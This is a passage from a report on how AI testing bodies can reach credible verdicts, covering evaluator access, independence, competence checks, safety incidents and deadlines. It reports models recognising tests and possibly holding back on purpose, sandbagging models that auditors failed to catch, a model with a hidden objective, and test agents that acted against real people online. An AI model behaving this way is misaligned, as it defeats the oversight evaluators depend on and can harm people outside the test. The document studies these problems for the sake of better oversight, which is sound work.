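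The equation organises the problem more than it solves it, because nobody can observe a model's true quality and subtract it from the score. But results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) fit the pattern. Its narrower set of cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, even under the token cap. AISI acknowledges that this puts some of the newest models at the limit of what the suite can measure. No model can score higher on those six tasks, so the next one could be much more dangerous and get the same result.

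Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the live questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them. This would slow the leaks, but the questions would still become too easy as models improve. Someone would have to keep writing harder ones, which few experts can do.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the one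 from the test as more test-like about 83% of the time.

In that study the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. But models also mention being tested without being asked. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. Its researchers then suppressed patterns inside the model associated with this awareness, and misbehaviour increased in some tests. This is better evidence than the remarks alone because it suggests that the awareness affected the model's behaviour.

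Both measurements concern models from 2025. Current systems are more capable and may well be at least as good at recognising tests. The share of transcripts in which a model mentions a test is only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises one, because it can do so without writing it down.

A model's ability to detect tests undermines the rule of three in particular. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 runs but detects that 250 of them are tests. If those 250 runs reveal nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, the testers have only 50 useful runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 6%. In practice, they won't know which 50 are useful. They can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, or look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, which requires more than black-box access.

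A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less when the test shows that it can do something. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown the ability, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. Findings that a model behaves well or lacks an ability were already weaker, and awareness weakens them most because the model could hold back on purpose.

### A verdict that can survive these limits

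The AI Security Institute (AISI) has written at least one result in a form that allows for most of these problems. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes. It limited this estimate to its own setup, a budget of 2.5 million tokens for each task, and tasks "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". AISI put all of this into one clumsy sentence, but it would be hard to shorten without making it less accurate.

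A testing body could use a similar form for every verdict, stating the version tested, the conditions, the effort put into elicitation, the result with its uncertainty, what the testers left out, and an expiry date. The table applies this form to the newer Mythos checkpoint on The Last Ones. The results and conditions come from AISI, but the interval and the expiry rule do not.

| Part of the verdict | Example |
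|---|---|
| Named version | The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, with an exact identifier |
| Conditions | One simulated company network; access already gained; no active defenders; no penalty for alarms |
| Elicitation effort | Ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each |
| Result and uncertainty | Complete takeover in 6 of 10 attempts; 95% interval of about 26% to 88% |
| Not tested | Well-defended networks; gaining the first access; larger budgets |
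| Expiry | Review after four months, or earlier if the model or its tools change substantially |

The expiry date matters most for findings that a model cannot do something. A named version never changes, so a finding that it can take over the network remains true, but a finding that it cannot may become false as soon as someone writes better tools for it. A statement about the best models on the market may also become false with the next release. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, so four months is a sensible starting point for findings of inability in this field. The period could be longer in a field with slower progress.

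Naming the version also raises the question of which version to test. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by staff at the AI Security Institute, says that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A verdict on the model that customers use doesn't cover a stronger one that its developer is already using internally, and a reader might not realise this unless the verdict lists the stronger model under "not tested".

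The conditions tend to disappear as a finding spreads. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* explained the research behind the prime minister's warning, reporting that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every eight months, and later in under five. It omitted that the figures came from a narrow set of tasks, and that AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of them and estimated the rest. Few journalists would include all that, so a testing body needs to put the most important limit in the same sentence as the result.

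### The letter of 30 November

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which AISI published on 30 November at Burnham's request. The central point of their advice was that no reliable evidence shows present safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

This is a legitimate finding about the state of the evidence, but it is not a verdict in the sense used here. It concerns systems that do not exist yet, so it can't specify a version, conditions or a number of runs. A safety method that works on today's models might fail on a stronger one that recognises more tests or finds more ways around restrictions, and no number of clean runs on today's models could rule this out.

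Burnham can fairly tell developers that they haven't shown they can control much stronger systems. He could not cite the letter as proof that developers will lose control, because a lack of evidence that the methods will work is not evidence that they will fail.

The evidence behind the letter is uneven. According to Inc. Russia, the directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. Some of the most striking figures show how much of their research the companies delegate to AI. Each OpenAI researcher, for example, now manages almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors acknowledged that many of the statistics came from the developers' internal estimates. They also said they did not know when or how much progress would speed up, and that shortages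 of computing power or training data could slow it. Burnham was less cautious when he told MPs that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

The letter warns that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement may appear only after the process has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays Politico's account. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day, adds that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI systems can do. If so, a positive test result might arrive too late to be useful. Ministers would have to decide beforehand whether developers must show that their controls work before building much stronger systems, or whether the government must first show that they don't. Tests can inform that choice, but it is a decision about who should bear the risk of being wrong.

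The directors could still have borrowed two parts of the bounded form. "Much more capable" needs a definition, such as a system that completes particular research projects without human help. The advice also needs a review date and a description of the evidence that would change it. For instance, AISI could say it would reconsider if a safety method kept working across three successive generations of models, in tests run by people who had not designed it. Otherwise, developers cannot show that the warning no longer applies, and the public cannot tell whether AISI still believes it.

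## Practical criteria for a credible verdict

A testing body can state all the limits of a verdict and still be wrong, or be under pressure to leave something out. Most people who use the verdict can't repeat the test, so a bank deciding whether to install a model, or an official in a country with no testing institute, has to judge the testers instead.

Surveys suggest what people want from a tester, but the three described here don't show whether people would believe AISI if it contradicted OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Fathom, the group that promotes IVOs, in which 56% of Americans would entrust the development of AI guardrails to "independent subject matter experts". That figure is less informative than it looks, because few people would choose someone who was neither independent nor expert, and the question was about writing rules rather than judging tests. In a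 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI. Respondents to a third survey, by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), rated a mixture of IVOs and other checks at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

Evaluators have tried to define independence more exactly in a standard called AEF-1 (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025). It comes from a network of organisations that Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as "working in the public interest". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its minimum conditions. Evaluators need to be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally to study its internals. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests. They must control the scope, the methods and how results are presented, and be open about how they worked.

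In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits were unlikely to hold AI developers to account unless the institutions around the audits were carefully designed. Outside auditors need legal protection, for example, because researchers who probe a model may lose their accounts or face legal threats. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for such protection.

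An incompetent team could meet every AEF-1 condition that Adan and colleagues list. The criteria below therefore add competence, correction of errors and safe conduct.

| Criterion | Failure it prevents | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of question and method | The developer steers testers towards what its model does well | A purpose written down before testing; a list of tests the developer refused or narrowed |
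| Adequate access | Testers miss a danger because they saw too little | What they could see and change, for how long, and what they asked for but did not get |
| Demonstrated competence | A team that could not have found the problem reports that there is none | Results of blind tests, replications and scored predictions |
| No financial stake | Testers go easy on a company that pays them or may do so later | Funding, contracts, shareholdings and recent employers |
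| Right to publish | Only good news gets out | The publication terms, past unfavourable findings and a log of redactions |
| Traceable record | Nobody can tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion | The exact version, settings, scoring rules and logs |
| Correction of errors | People go on using a finding that the body knows is wrong | Dated corrections, sent to everyone who received the original |
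| Safe conduct | The test itself harms someone | A containment plan, incident reports and inspection by people outside the team |

A developer can promise to let testers choose their own questions, then give them access to a model on terms that suit only some of those questions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims "where appropriate". Such confirmation is useful, but the developer has already chosen the claims. A ministry worried about attacks on water pumps, for example, learns little from confirmation that a model refuses chemistry questions.

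Testers should define an evaluation's purpose before they begin. France's AI evaluation institute recommends settling which decision the work will inform and what result would change that decision, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Publishing the purpose beside the results lets readers see whether the testers answered the original question or an easier one.

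### How much evaluators are allowed to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the main case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Testers with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose a model has a planted backdoor triggered by a particular sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰ such sequences, so a tester who tried a billion at random would have about one chance in 100 billion of finding it. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box access, which lets them study and alter a model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documents, data and internal test results.

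Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives testers a partial view of the model's internals. It often includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each next fragment of text. Suppose a dangerous reply would begin with four particular fragments, and the model gives each, in turn, a probability of 0.1. The chance of all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. A tester who only reads replies would need thousands of attempts to see that opening once, while one with log-probabilities can calculate its chance almost immediately. The calculation covers only that wording, so the total chance of a dangerous reply may be higher.

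*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
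| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training on the testers' own data | Substantial, such as how well each safety filter performs | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get only black-box access, limited information they can't verify, and days rather than weeks to test. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Some developers have become more open, for example by letting evaluators read a model's written reasoning. In one evaluation, OpenAI also assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This assurance was better than nothing, but METR could not learn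 from it what OpenAI had tested.

Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. An expert can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions can probably control these risks. Testers can work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers, or on site with temporary accounts and a record of every file they open. This seems right for a handful of vetted public employees, but the precautions would be harder to manage for dozens of competing firms.

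The three levels rest on published work and discussions with experts. More direct evidence that deeper access matters comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the aim. Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth had only black-box access and no training data, and it failed. Four teams are too few to measure the benefit precisely, and the contest can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data.

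An evaluator could have complete access to an AI system and still not understand what it saw. Rost (2026) is right about this in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, where he doubts that disclosure is enough for the most capable systems. But he goes too far when he argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not help if a model detects a test and changes its behaviour. Anthropic's researchers learned something about Claude Sonnet 4.5 by intervening inside the model to suppress its awareness of tests.

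Of the three public bodies, the EU AI Office has the best access on paper. A draft of the Commission's testing rules covered every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed the draft partly because it would reduce the risk of long legal battles over the AI Act's vaguer wording.

### Taking part without being in charge

Adan and colleagues show why a reader should find out what each institute did before trusting a joint report by ten institutes more than a report by one. Their framework, PAAI, covers power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into authority over a test's design and authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, funding and models it needs. Access means the terms on which evaluators can use that infrastructure. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and suits the place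 its results are meant to inform. Independence is the ability to choose what to test, publish the results and continue without anyone's permission.

Three researchers applied PAAI to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. Each researcher coded every project independently, using public documents, and the three then settled their differences by discussion.

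In four of the projects, African participants had little or no control over the design or the infrastructure. For one of these, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, while researchers in Spain designed the model and did the analysis. The study ran on one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware did not keep the hospitals out of that work. In five other projects, African researchers led the design but had no infrastructure of their own. One was Uhura, a set of science and truthfulness questions in six African languages by the research community Masakhane. OpenAI gave the project free credits to test models, including its own, and employed several of the co-authors.

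African teams controlled the design and at least part of the infrastructure in the remaining three projects. Adan and colleagues rate two of these as highly independent. In one, SAfriSenti, South African universities studied more than 115,000 tweets without dedicated funding, using their own computers and some paid cloud services. So an evaluator can be independent on a small budget if its question is modest. Testing the newest models for dangerous abilities costs far more, and no project in the sample had access to a model before release.

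This study's definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so control of infrastructure and independence were bound to go together, as the study acknowledges. The more informative result is that control over design alone never brought more than partial independence.

Adan and colleagues then examined three joint tests by the international network of institutes, published between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models, and Britain and Singapore led parts of all three. Kenya's role grew from marking answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform. Canada is much richer than Kenya, but there is no record of it running a model in these tests either. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether Canada had chosen that role.

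Who controls the test can affect the result. In the July 2025 exercise, the institutes used AI models to score the answers, and these disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. The disagreement was generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring. With control, they could have tried to correct the scorer, though the study does not show that they would have succeeded.

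A joint report should name the institute that ran the model, the one that wrote the scoring rules, and those that can repeat the test. Otherwise, readers may not realize that a report listing ten institutes describes an experiment by only one of them.

### Checking the testers' competence

Blind tests show whether a qualified tester is actually good at the job. American law requires medical laboratories to analyse samples from outside programmes, whose organisers already know what the samples contain. Laboratory staff know that these samples are tests and may take extra care with them. To avoid this problem, the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes invented cases in with real ones without telling staff which are which.

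An outside coordinator could test the body itself by preparing eight models, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to hide a dangerous ability in it. The body would then report which models had the ability. Someone guessing would get at least seven right only about 3.5% of the time. The unaltered models matter as much as the altered ones, because without them a team that reported a dangerous ability every time would get a perfect score.

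AISI has tried an exercise of this kind. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, including AISI researchers, one team trained five models, some of them to perform below their ability under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify those models. The result is uncomfortable for an institute that reports what models cannot do, and AISI deserves credit for publishing it. It is also better evidence of how reliable such reports are than the size of AISI's staff.

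Paskov and colleagues propose a taskforce that would periodically review outside evaluators and audit the AI Office's own evaluations. The AI Office may need such an audit most, because its evaluations could be used to fine a company.

Replication tests a particular finding. A second institute can repeat the procedure on the same version of the model, which may reveal a mistake in how the first institute ran or recorded the test. It can also try to answer the question with a different procedure, which may reveal a mistake in the method. Many institutes share tools, so if two of them use AISI's Inspect software and it has a fault, they could agree on the same wrong answer. The developer must also keep the tested version available after releasing a newer one. Charnock and colleagues list this among the benefits of stable access.

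Some of the joint tests included real replication. In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan ran their own tests. An institute that only marks answers from someone else's run can check the scoring, but it cannot check whether the test was run properly.

Predictions test judgement, which matters when a body advises ministers about models that do not exist yet. Suppose AISI says there is an 80% chance that some model will complete a certain simulated attack by June. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. AISI would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if a model completed the attack and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if none did. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25 every time, and AISI's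 average over 50 predictions would show whether it did better than that. Outsiders should set some of the questions, because a cautious institute could otherwise fill its record with easy ones. A few dated predictions would also have made AISI's November letter to the prime minister easier to judge later.

### Money, publication and secrets

A testing body can have a financial stake in its verdict without being paid a fee. Adan and colleagues cite the argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead them to lose access, even if nobody censors them. Taxpayers fund AISI's salaries, but it still needs developers to keep sending it models. An outsider can check shareholdings and recent employers more easily than this pressure, which is visible only in whether a body publishes findings that embarrass the companies it relies on.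 Direct payment by the developer raises further problems, and there is experimental evidence about them from other industries.

SecureBio, the private nonprofit that tests for biological threats, promises to disclose its funding and other conflicts of interest and to keep control of its methods, analysis and public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction. This is sensible if they mark only real secrets as confidential. Readers could judge that better if each report listed the number of redactions, the reason for each, and whether the evaluator thought the missing evidence affected the conclusion. Governments can also suppress results, including those of their own institutes.

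Secrecy can keep test questions out of training data and hazardous details away from criminals. Canada's institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should be as open as possible by default. They should always disclose the purpose, method, model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest, but they may withhold hazardous details, such as questions about chemical weapons or methods that got around a safeguard. The AI Security Institute reported that the network's members had not yet settled exactly what to share.

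A body that keeps its test questions private can publish a few retired ones as examples. Before the test, it can also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A reviewer who sees the questions later can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results. The fingerprint does not show whether the questions were good, so a second institute should hold a full copy and examine them.

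For hazardous findings, a public body can publish the conclusion and a general account of the method, and let reviewers with security clearance read the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It is meant for developers' reports, but public bodies could use it too. Trade secrets need protection for the shortest time, since a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years, so a body could give each commercial redaction an end date.

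Institutes also have to decide what to tell one another. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Sharing information with ten governments makes it harder to keep secret, but governments are less likely to believe a finding that only one of them has seen.

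A body needs a complete record to support whatever it publishes. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the international network under its new name, covers much of what that record should contain. If testers adjust their prompts or scoring between runs, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the result. If they use an AI model to score answers, they should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. The disagreements in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili show why that sample has to include every language in the test. A reviewer should be able to pick a run at random and trace it from the original logs to the sentence in the report that relies on it.

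### Mistakes and accidents

Public corrections, such as Epoch AI's new version of FrontierMath, are a good sign. A body that has tested dozens of models and never corrected a result has either been extraordinarily careful or been reluctant to look for errors. When a testing body reissues its work, it should also tell everyone who received the original finding what was wrong and whether the conclusion still holds, because officials and companies may already have acted on the first version.

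Someone outside the body must also be able to make it answer a complaint. Rost uses three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can see what an organisation did, a competent forum can make it explain itself, and that forum can impose consequences. A correction page on a website meets part of the first condition. For a government institute, the forum might be a parliamentary committee with technical advisers or a panel of scientists that can require a new test.

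A testing body's credibility also depends on conducting its tests safely. AISI suspended some of its testing because its test agents had acted against real people and organisations online, an incident it reported in August 2026. The suspension was probably right, but it left the government with less evidence about a model it was worried about.

Such an accident can also spoil the results. Once an agent leaves the planned exercise, its score no longer measures only the task the testers set, and outsiders can reasonably ask whether the testers understood the rest of their experiment. AISI's candour helped its reputation, and other testing bodies should be as candid. But outsiders need more than AISI's own account to know that it has fixed the problem.

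A body could meet this criterion by keeping agents off the open internet by default and writing a plan for any exception. Someone with the authority to stop the run would watch each exception live. Inspectors from outside the team would check the arrangements before the tests and read the logs after any incident. Restricting internet access can make a test less realistic, because a real attacker would have the whole internet. Testers can build imitation websites for agents to attack, and should state in the verdict where the imitation falls short.

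### Three public bodies against the criteria

The table applies the criteria to AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office as they stood at the end of November 2026. "Unknown" means outsiders have too little public evidence to judge, so a body with many unknowns may still meet the criteria. The competence row draws partly on the joint tests that Adan and colleagues studied.

| Criterion | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
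|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of question and method | Partly met: developers decide whether to share a model and on what terms | Partly met: needs developers' agreement, except for open-weight models | Met in law for models on the market; unknown in practice |
| Adequate access | Partly met: tests models before release, sometimes with safeguards off, but sees no training records | Has pre-release access; depth unknown | Strong in law, including weights, but no general right before release; unknown in practice |
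| Demonstrated competence | Partly met: ran models in all three joint tests and published a blind exercise that its testers failed; record of scored predictions unknown | Ran models in the 2024 joint test; blind tests and scored predictions unknown | Ran cyber tests in the July 2025 joint test; blind tests and scored predictions unknown |
| No financial stake | Publicly funded; depends on developers for access; full staff interests unknown | Publicly funded; depends on developers for access; staff interests unknown | Publicly funded; must check appointed experts' ties to developers; staff interests unknown |
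| Right to publish | Partly met: publishes some findings on named models; terms of its agreements unknown | Not met in practice: had stopped publishing its research by November | Unknown |
| Traceable record | Partly met: publishes conditions and limits for some tests; outside access to full logs unknown | Unknown for recent tests | Unknown |
| Correction of errors | Partly met: disclosed its own test incident; standing procedure unknown | Unknown | Courts can review the Commission's decisions; procedure for correcting test results unknown |
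| Safe conduct | Not met in the tests it reported in August 2026; effect of later changes unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

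## How fast a credible verdict can be given

Replication, blind tests and careful reading of logs take time, and officials often need advice before the testers have finished. The wait depends mainly on what the body wants to claim. Testers can show within days that a model can do something dangerous. They may need weeks to say how well its safeguards hold, and measuring how much it helps real people can take most of a year.

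The best-known quick verdict is the AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview. It came six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, though the institute may have started testing earlier. The institute ran each capture-the-flag task only about five times and made ten attempts at its simulated company network. That was enough to support its advice that companies install security updates, restrict access and keep proper logs.

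*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model's failure at the industrial range, Cooling Tower, was out of date a month after the launch.

### A laboratory trial that took eight months

The slowest evidence comes from watching people use a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. The study recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the web.

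The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They got safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

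Four of the 77 people with AI managed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% without it, but chance could plausibly explain that gap. The AI group also got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the main result is inconclusive. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial does support the narrower claim that mid-2025 models did not enable most beginners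 to do this work within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this result as a worst case, because more skilled users or better tools might get more out of the same models.

The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the first session. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and participants got access to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. By publication, newer models had superseded the ones in the trial. Of the 237 days, 180 came after the laboratory work had finished, and a public body could save some of that time by showing officials preliminary results in confidence. But extra computing power would not shorten the days cells take to grow or the weeks people take to learn.

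The trial came too late to guide decisions about releasing those models, but it can still help officials interpret faster tests. Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, yet the beginners in the trial got at most modest help from them. An official who sees a high score on a new biology test therefore has reason to ask whether anyone has tested the same skills in a laboratory.

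### How much time testers get

GPT-4 led for about a year on Epoch AI's index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the index adopted a new method on 4 November 2026, so the exact figure may shift. At the pace measured under the old method, the lead would have changed almost five times between the first session of the biology trial and its publication.

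Audit laws work on a slower cycle. Illinois will require yearly audits, and two federal proposals would require them every six months. If the lead changes every seven weeks, a yearly audit will coincide with about one leading model in seven, and an audit every six months with about one in four. Fixed cycles are better suited to things that change slowly, such as a developer's security, its record-keeping and whether it follows its own rules for releases, but testing of a new model needs to start when the model is ready.

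Public figures for the length of such tests are scarce, and most describe what a rule allows rather than what testers got.

| Case | Time for testing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Less than a week | What the testers actually had |
| EU code of practice | At least 20 working days for most evaluations | Guidance for developers |
| US order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Voluntary maximum |
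| Earlier draft of the US order | Up to 90 days | Dropped |

Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that the American limit of 30 days was a compromise, after technology companies pushed for less than the 90 days in the draft. The newspaper says the 30 days end at the planned release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says they end when the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which could leave more time before public release. The firm adds that the government's assessment may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which would save some work.

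The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check when the 30 days begin. If the period begins when the developer offers the model, and getting the testers' accounts working takes a week, the testers lose almost a quarter of their time.

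### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The best evidence on how deadlines affect official verdicts comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1992 Congress tied the agency's income from company fees to faster decisions on new drugs. The FDA aimed to decide 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for ordinary ones, later shortened to 10. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

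In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported that this speed might have reduced drug safety. Of the drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. One of its deputy directors objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported.

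Carpenter admitted that he had missed four or five of the severe warnings, but said the FDA's own records had gaps too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a handful would noticeably change the comparison. The 88 drugs are also only 28% of the total, which seems inconsistent with the deputy director's "vast majority", though the two sides may have meant different things by "just before".

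A later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. The study also compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, were 3.27 times as high as for the rest. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 32.

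Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff write the safety label and consult outside advisers. They found that fewer drugs went before an advisory committee after the deadlines came in. However, the deadline may not be to blame, because a drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review and reach the deadline for that reason. The researchers compared drugs with similar known characteristics, but could not rule out unrecorded differences.

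Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made this objection in *Time Enough for Safety* and also found errors in the data. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that the drugs approved then have more adverse effects, including deaths. These dates have little to do with any particular drug, so there is no obvious reason for riskier drugs to come up for a decision then, though officials may still choose which applications to hurry.

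Together, these studies make it likely that officials make worse decisions when they rush to finish, but they don't show how much worse. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, since patients got new drugs sooner. AI testers work in days rather than months, so the size of the effect could be quite different. A testing body should still take precautions in the last days of a test, when tired staff draw conclusions from the results. The simplest precaution is to let staff report on the due date that they don't have enough evidence yet.

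### Ways to save time

A body with standing access has its contracts, accounts and secure computers in place before a model arrives. There is also some encouraging evidence from the FDA, whose senior officials advise the makers of promising drugs throughout development under its Breakthrough Therapy programme. A study summarised in ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) found that the programme shortened late-stage development by 23%, and that the drugs were as safe after approval as similar ones. The FDA picks drugs with good early results, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial.

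Early access can mislead testers if they see an unfinished version of a model that differs from the one on sale. It can also lapse, as it did when AISI went 17 days without new American models. The Trump administration dropped its request that developers withhold them, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

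Testers also save time by writing their tests before the model arrives. FedScoop reports that the partnership behind the DualChem chemistry questions began in February 2025, more than a year and a half before the first benchmark came out. A body that started writing such questions when a model arrived would miss most release dates. Scale AI kept the questions away from models so that none could learn the answers. But a prepared test covers only the dangers its writers thought of, so some staff need time to explore each new model without a script.

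Automation shortens the test runs, because ten attempts run in parallel take no longer than the slowest one. The slowest step is then having people read the logs. If a test produces 1,000 logs and each takes ten minutes to read, one person needs about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. AI models can read the logs faster, but they make mistakes, as the institutes' joint tests showed. A body that needs a quick verdict could have people read every log behind its main finding and a random sample of the rest.

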